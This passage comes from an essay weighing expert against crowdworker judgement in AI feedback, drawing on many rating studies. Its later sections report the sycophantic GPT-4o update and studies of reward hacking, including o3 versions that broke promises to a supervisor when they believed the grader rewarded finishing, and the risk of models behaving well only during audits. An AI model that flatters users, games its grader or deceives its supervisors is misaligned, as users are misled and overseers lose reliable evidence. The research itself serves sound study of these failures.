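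Professional translators might share the tastes of the humans whose work they were judging, so it helps to have professionals point to actual mistakes. A separate group did this, marking each error in the text and assigning five points to most major errors and one to most minor ones. Another person can check a marked error, unlike a score of 4 out of 6. Machine translations averaged 2.9 times as many error points as ordinary human ones for English to German, and 1.5 times as many for Chinese to English.

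The professionals differed in strictness, much as classroom observers do. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient 3.50, a wider gap than the one between machine and human translations. These differences did little harm to the ranking because each professional judged all ten versions of the same documents. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of these professionals was about .58 for English to German and .41 for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a dependable ranking required about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, the harder pair.

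The translation systems are six years old, and current models are much better. Expertise probably matters more now, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

### Stories

Crowdworkers may judge badly because they lack expertise, hurry, or have nothing to compare a text with. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) provides evidence on all three. The study used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories soon wandered off the subject. Three crowdworkers and three English teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

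The table shows how much higher human stories scored on average than GPT-2's. The first column gives a range because the researchers had different crowdworkers rate the human stories on each of three days.

| Quality | Crowdworkers, one kind of story | Crowdworkers, both kinds side by side | Teachers, one kind at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −.08 to .06 | .01 | −.06 |
| Coherence | .10 to .29 | .44 | .65 |
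| Relevance to the prompt | .02 to .27 | .79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −.05 to .31 | .49 | .73 |

Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story rated human and GPT-2 stories almost the same. When they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap in their ratings grew to about two-thirds of the gap in the teachers' ratings. Preference data normally come from such side-by-side comparisons, so this second result, in which crowdworkers did much better, is more relevant to RLHF.

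Many crowdworkers also rushed. On average, 42 percent of the ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds per story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for one by GPT-2. The teachers had more practice too. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most crowdworkers rated only one or two. The study shows that these teachers were better raters, but not how much of their advantage came from knowing about writing.

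*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the design with different English teachers and without the week's break. These teachers also preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where the difference was unclear.

Experts and lay readers can disagree outright about better AI prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American postgraduate writing programmes, and three language models to imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI. No writer judged their own work.

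When the models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the writers preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of cases. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained one of the models further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, and the writers preferred the AI version in 62 percent of cases. Lay readers preferred the AI versions both times. They mostly cited flow and clarity to explain their choices, while the writers mostly cited voice, imagery and syntax.

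The writers evidently noticed a difference between the two kinds of AI prose, but that difference did not change the lay readers' overall preference. Whether this makes the writers better judges depends on what the prose is for. A publisher of literary fiction would want the writers' opinion, but a company whose customers want a pleasant story could reasonably prefer the opinion of lay readers.

### Confident mistakes

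A popular answer can be factually wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in AI answers and another group give the same answers an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such scores would therefore penalize factual errors only weakly.

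Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or with great authority. For each type of error, they checked 300 answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated at .68 with the overall score, although good answers may sound more assertive for legitimate reasons.

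This looks very much like the Dr Fox lecture, with an authoritative tone in place of content. But the "experts" here were the three researchers, who knew the hypothesis and had no special knowledge of the products, news stories and how-to guides in the answers. Their advantage was careful checking. A crowdworker with more time and a search engine might have done as well, so the result supports checking facts and only indirectly supports hiring specialists.

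The crowdworkers also let a general impression affect their judgement of particular errors. When an answer belonged to a different question, they marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. Schoolteachers who observed one another in England similarly struggled to judge ten skills separately.

Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models whose answers had the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

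### Distress, illness and abuse

Three studies from 2026 compare how experts and lay people judge the kind of personal advice that chatbots give. The most detailed, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.6 to answer Reddit posts in which people complained or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

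Raters looked for three behaviours: soothing, which comforts the person; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 answers, and 94 lay adults scored those and 30 more, with about three people per answer. The figures below are on similar scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce.

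| Behaviour | Two clinically trained raters | Two lay raters | Lay average with clinical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | .80 | .27 | .53 |
| Reframing | .69 | .26 | .51 |
| Endorsing | .40 | .08 | .41 |

Of the 30 cases in which both clinical raters saw endorsement, a majority of the lay raters saw it in only 18 (60 percent), a gap that Chi and colleagues call a blind spot.

Their own figures allow a milder reading. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three lay raters who agree at .08 has a reliability of only about .21, and the average of two clinical raters who agree at .40 has a reliability of .57. If both groups were noticing exactly the same thing, their averages should correlate at about

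√(.21 × .57) = .35

The actual agreement was slightly higher, at .41. So lay people may see endorsement after all, but each is so unreliable that three are not enough. On these figures, reaching a reliability of .80 would take 46 lay raters or six clinical raters. Both numbers are rough, because the interval around the lay reliability of .08 includes zero and the interval around the clinical reliability of .40 runs from .04 to .64.

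The helpfulness ratings are more worrying for RLHF, since they are closer to what developers collect. Lay people gave the friend's answers 2.87 out of 4 on average and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter. Yet across the full set of answers, the friend endorsed people's views more and reframed them less. A reward model trained on those helpfulness ratings would learn almost nothing about that difference in behavior, however many people supplied them. A developer who cares about endorsement has to ask raters about it directly. Agreeing with somebody who is upset is not always bad, though, and Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards.

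*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared ten lay people with five physicians as judges of chatbots' answers to medical questions. The lay people rated all three chatbots favourably and hardly distinguished them, but the chatbots may have been about equally good, and few of the answers contained invented facts. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete, so rewarding ease of understanding could reduce accuracy somewhat. With Gemini, however, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate.

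*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines LLM advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking a phone. Participants rated how confident they felt about the advice and how hard it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and the other answers. With only 22 perfect answers, the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, clear instructions that leave out a danger could harm someone facing this abuse, and a rating of how easy the instructions are to follow would not reveal the omission.

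### Do experts agree with each other?

If two experts often disagree, a developer who hires one of them gets that expert's opinion rather than the profession's. For example, agreement between the two clinical raters was .40 for endorsing.

*BiGraph-Diffuse* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Three licensed psychologists from different schools of therapy scored 100 AI counselling dialogues on four qualities, and the reliability of a single psychologist's score was .847. The result calls for a little caution because the researchers were testing their own model, which came out best. It still shows that mental health professionals can agree when they share a scoring guide, though their task may also have been easier than deciding whether a sympathetic answer takes sides.

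Agreement can be low even among people who mark writing for a living. Karpinska's three teachers rated GPT-2's stories, and their agreement was .54 on relevance, .17 on coherence and −.07 on likability, the last of which is no better than chance. Two of the teachers later discussed the stories they had differed on most, leaving out likability. In about a fifth of cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own first rating. They settled 80 percent of the remaining disagreements through discussion, and the rest were due to differences in how strict they were.

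Business proposals seem even harder to judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5 percent rose by a point and 25 percent fell by a point. These changes were small, and the sample could have been as small as eight scores, since the shares are all exact eighths.

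Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model imitate each expert. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate when told how the expert claimed to decide than when given only the expert's background. The experts may not know exactly how they judge, or they may have described their methods differently afterward.

The model matched experts' scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and how specific the proposal was, but only 4 percent of the time on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that value judgements are harder to learn than judgements based on the text. I find this less convincing because random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10 percent of the time, so at 4 percent the model was probably scoring consistently too high or too low. Market size also depends on knowledge from outside the proposal, yet it was among the easiest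 to imitate.

Ordinary raters are inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In one dataset, a fifth of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, one person rated the harmfulness of two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

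Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not express a preference, because people with no opinion will still answer if asked. When they removed the least consistent raters from the second dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent raters also judged requests to be more harmful, by about 13 points on average.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because someone who gives nearly everything 95 will be very consistent and will also find a great deal of harm. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes. Still, the finding shows that a developer's choice of raters can decide what the model learns to refuse, even when all the raters are ordinary members of the public.

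How a question is asked affects ratings about as much as who answers it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate 720 pairs of answers from a well-known RLHF dataset. The students scored each answer separately and, at another time, chose between the two. Two students made the same choice 59 percent of the time. A student's choice matched their own scores 60 percent of the time, which is hardly better, though the difference is somewhat larger (.50 against .40) on a measure that allows for chance and near misses. Few pairs were hard to agree on in both formats, so most of the disagreement did not come from the answers themselves.

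### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

Some tasks can be judged without a vote. Lambert describes creating preference data for a mathematics problem by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, and a program can check whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. When a program can't check the output, a person sometimes can, as when a translator marks a mistranslated word. If two experts disagree about such a case, at least one is wrong, and they can usually find out who.

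Whether a story is moving or a joke is offensive is another matter. Experts may disagree about these because they value different things, and averaging their scores can produce a verdict that none of them holds. Coyne's account helps here, because it separates three jobs that a rater might be doing:

- **Extending the developer's own judgement.** The best rater is whoever most reliably decides as the developer would, and the developer may overrule a rater who doesn't.
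- **Providing evidence.** If the evidence concerns a fact, such as a drug dose, the rater needs to know the subject. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, a representative sample of that community will do better than a panel of professors.
- **Exercising authority.** Here the raters help to decide how the model should behave, somewhat like a jury, and what qualifies them is that they represent the public.

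The case for preferring experts is clear only on questions of fact. It also makes sense to look for close agreement on those questions, but it would be odd to demand it from people whose job is to represent a divided public.

Many answers call for more than one kind of judgment. A lawyer can check whether the cases cited in legal advice exist and support the argument, but whether to settle or go to court depends partly on how much risk the client will accept. A single score doesn't show which part of the answer the rater disliked. Coyne recommends splitting the task and choosing raters separately for each part.

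Most of the comparisons above treat the experts' view as correct and count how often other people disagree. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as in Strong and colleagues' video experiments. To find out whether experts judge an AI tutor better than its users do, researchers could have teachers and students rate the same explanations, then test two weeks later what students had learned from each, as Roy and colleagues did with the e-Proofs.

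## How should AI feedback be divided between experts and crowdworkers?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had used expert review as a check on user approval, but it went with the users when the two conflicted.

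### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company ran automated tests, had its own specialists talk to the model at length, and tried it on a small number of users. The specialists were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, so they were experts in chatbot behaviour rather than in medicine or psychology. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

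The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's user tests also counted such ratings. A model trained to win users' approval will probably win it in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, so the ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

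Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had identified a specific fault that it could have tested for. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI had none in its release process.

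Ordinary users noticed the problem too. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out, and by Sunday, two days later, OpenAI had decided to reverse it. The failure was therefore partly in measurement, since ratings of single answers and counts of returning users did not capture what bothered people about the model.

### What carries over from teaching

A second judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the first judge's, as the invented example of learning and charm showed. There is good reason to expect this with AI, because a tester looking for flattery is less likely to reward it than a user who is enjoying it. But the tester's advantage may come less from expertise than from having no stake in the user's business plan or quarrel. In *Preference Data*, Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers,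 since a different rater might reward sycophancy less. A crowdworker could fill that role for much less money than a psychiatrist, but having no stake probably isn't enough. The lay people in Chi and colleagues' study rated answers to strangers' problems and still found the more endorsing answers about as helpful as the others.

A single expert's scores can also be unreliable, as a single classroom observer's are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Although they shared a rubric, the reliability of their scores ranged from only .09 to .30. If those figures describe a single psychiatrist's score, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching a reliability of .80 would take roughly 10 to 40 psychiatrists.

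More psychiatrists might not help, however, because the disagreement was systematic. It was greatest on suicide and self-harm, and some raters consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one rater put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed the person's culture. With three raters, the study shows that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often.

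Other clinicians have agreed much better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot conversations with a different rubric, and their agreement was about .77. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This is harder to interpret because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many answers were undesirable. If half were, chance would produce 50 percent agreement, and agreement beyond chance would be .42 to .54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If only a fifth were, chance would produce 68 percent, and agreement beyond chance would be .09 to .28.

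In schools, researchers learned more from scores for specific teaching behaviours than from observers' overall impressions. Specific criteria should help with AI too, partly because managers find them harder to dismiss. "It now takes the user's side in twice as many quarrels" is a stronger objection to a release than "it feels off". The GPT-4o update is the best counterexample, since the overall impression was right and none of the specific tests measured the fault. A list of criteria covers only the faults its author thought of, but experts who talk freely with a model can find new ones, and the developer can then write a test for each.

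Even good experts may change little if they have no power over the decision. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. In October 2025 it also set up an outside council of researchers, whose role is advisory, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that these advisers unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming. The advice may have contributed to the delay, but so may the company's age-detection system, which misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

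The main argument against giving experts a veto is that they would block too many good updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad updates and 30 percent of the good ones. Out of every 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 35, of which only eight are bad. A veto based on unease would therefore block more than three good updates for every bad one. Letting experts delay a release while somebody runs a specific test would do much less harm. Giving experts power can also change what they are willing to say, as seems to happen when school principals score teachers they have to keep working with.

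### Training against a grader

A lecturer who learns that the department's observer likes group work may add some before the next visit, but adapts slowly because there are one or two visits a year. Training adjusts an AI model over a huge number of scored answers, so anything that raises the score becomes more common, even if the higher score is a mistake.

Suppose an expert's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus the effect of a quirk, such as a fondness for long answers. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. A model writes 100 answers, and the developer picks the one with the highest score. The best of 100 is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the standard deviation of the score is √2, so the winner scores about 3.55 above average. Half of this comes from quality and half from the quirk, so the expert overrates the winner by about 1.77.

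Suppose a second expert, who took no part in the choice, scores the same answer. If this expert's quirks are unrelated to the first expert's, the score will average 1.77, which is correct. If their quirks correlate at .5, it will average 2.66, and half of the error will remain. Expert ratings are therefore more useful as a check when the developer keeps them out of training, but a held-out expert still can't reveal an error that both experts share.

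Better experts have smaller quirks, but a model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves just like one that does what its developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models had learned about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and trained a second copy to believe the reverse.

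Each copy then did a coding task that required a certain tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
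| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9 percent figure matters as much as the 87 percent figure. A model like the late version would look very honest to any grader it expected to reward honesty, so a good score would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports. On neutral coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while their choices between users and leadership changed much less.

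The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, with an automated grader. Applying it to human experts is a reasonable inference because training uses only the score, not the grader's qualifications.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge supplied the reward by deciding which criteria on a list each answer met. As a held-out check, three stronger AI models from different companies judged the same answers but had no influence on training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected.

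| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with outside judges before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with outside judges before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that all outside judges rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that all outside judges rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

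A developer who tested the weak judge only before training might have thought its 83 percent agreement was adequate. After the model adapted to the judge, most of the new credits the judge gave in medicine were wrong by the outside judges' standard. The reward kept rising while the outside judges' scores levelled off, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

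The outside judge doesn't have to be perfect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between a training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, and notes that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. So an expert who marks everything half a point too low can still reveal that a model is learning to exploit its grader. But if both judges overrate confident answers and training makes the model more confident, their scores will rise together and the gap will stay small.

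A held-out check also becomes less reliable with use. If a developer audits five versions of a model and releases the one that experts rate highest, the audit becomes a form of selection. Under the assumptions of the example above, the released version's score would be about .8 too high. A model that recognises an audit may also behave well only during it, so the conversations that experts review should look like any others.

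### Whose judgement should count?

The right choice among Coyne's three roles for raters depends on what would make an answer correct.

| Question | Raters' role | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
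| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the developer's judgement | People who would decide as the developer would |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group |

The question about the election has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that whether a chatbot should give that answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy that political experts have no special right to settle.

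The raters' role also determines how a developer should combine and check their ratings. A majority vote makes sense for a medication dose, but when the question is whether something is offensive, the share of people who object is the answer, so removing the dissenters would spoil the data. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject raters who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This was a sensible way to extend the researchers' judgement, but it meant the raters' agreement was not independent evidence that the researchers were right.

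On this view, the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off were extending OpenAI's judgement, because they compared the model with the company's own idea of good behaviour. Users' thumbs-up ratings are harder to classify. They are good evidence of what people like, which should usually decide questions of tone, length and warmth. Coyne leaves style mainly to the developer, whose product it is, but a developer can also let each user choose. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late 2025 customers could pick a personality for ChatGPT. Whether an answer feeds a user's delusion is a different kind of question, and that user's approval is very poor evidence about it.

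The two kinds of question can't always be separated, because a warm tone and an uncritical answer often come together. Even in medicine, deciding how much risk to accept to keep a suicidal person talking depends partly on values. If three psychiatrists disagree, the developer has to choose a policy and take responsibility for it. Coyne warns that a company can seem to hand responsibility to its raters while still controlling the outcome, for instance by choosing raters who already agree with it.

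### Where should expert time go?

The simplest design is to have crowdworkers or an AI judge rate everything, and have experts audit a small random sample by rating it again. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), human experts spent a total of about 80 to 170 hours rating 1,000 conversations with ten alternative answers each. AI judges broadly followed the experts' ratings but gave inflated scores.

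An audit can correct that sort of inflation. Suppose an AI judge's scores for a million answers average 4.70 out of 5. On a random sample of 400 of those answers, its scores average 4.75 and experts' scores average 4.45. The judge's scores are therefore about .30 too high, and the best estimate for the million is 4.40. This correction depends on random selection. The 1,000 conversations in the mental health study were curated, so the inflation there may differ from the inflation in everyday use.

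Random samples are nearly useless for studying rare dangers. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. OpenAI instead had clinicians compare models on deliberately difficult conversations, including 677 about mental health problems such as psychosis. Finding that many by random sampling would have required nearly seven million messages. The clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This result is useful evidence of improvement, but the review was not clearly separate from training. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, and the clinicians who supported the work did jobs that included writing ideal answers and rating the model's answers.

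Another design sends experts only the difficult cases, such as those on which crowdworkers disagree. Suppose three crowdworkers judge each answer. If each has a 70 percent chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong less than 3 percent of the time, so few mistakes will go unreviewed. But a confident falsehood that fools 80 percent of people will fool all three 51 percent of the time, and then no expert will see it. Choosing cases by subject, such as drug doses or self-harm, avoids this problem, as does adding a random sample of the cases that seemed easy.

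Routing also sends experts the cases they may agree on least. Jafari and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and agreed most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so a developer may need several experts for each hard case and only one for an easier case. Lambert says that developers also have to book expert raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000.

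Experts' time goes further when they write rubrics. Preference data are most useful when they cover answers from the model being trained, so ratings of an old version lose value, but someone else can apply a good rubric to each new version. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, an AI judge using a rubric agreed with the clinicians' consensus at .81, about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. But nobody was training a model to satisfy that judge, and the weak judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues also did tolerably well until a model had adapted to it.

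The rubric may be incomplete. Even with the strong judge, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Experts who write a rubric should therefore also rate some answers without it.

The last design gives a crowdworker an AI-written critique that points out possible faults in the answer. This could make up for missing knowledge, because checking a claim that a dose is wrong is easier than noticing the error unaided. However, the critic may miss the same errors as other models. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of cases, for example, a criterion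 required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one.

Critiques might also make raters less careful, as the e-Proofs' commentary seemed to reduce the effort students put into a proof. If the developer rewards the critic whenever raters accept its criticisms, the critic will learn to produce persuasive criticisms, which may be wrong. A developer could test for both problems by giving crowdworkers some critiques that experts know to be wrong and counting how often the crowdworkers accept them.
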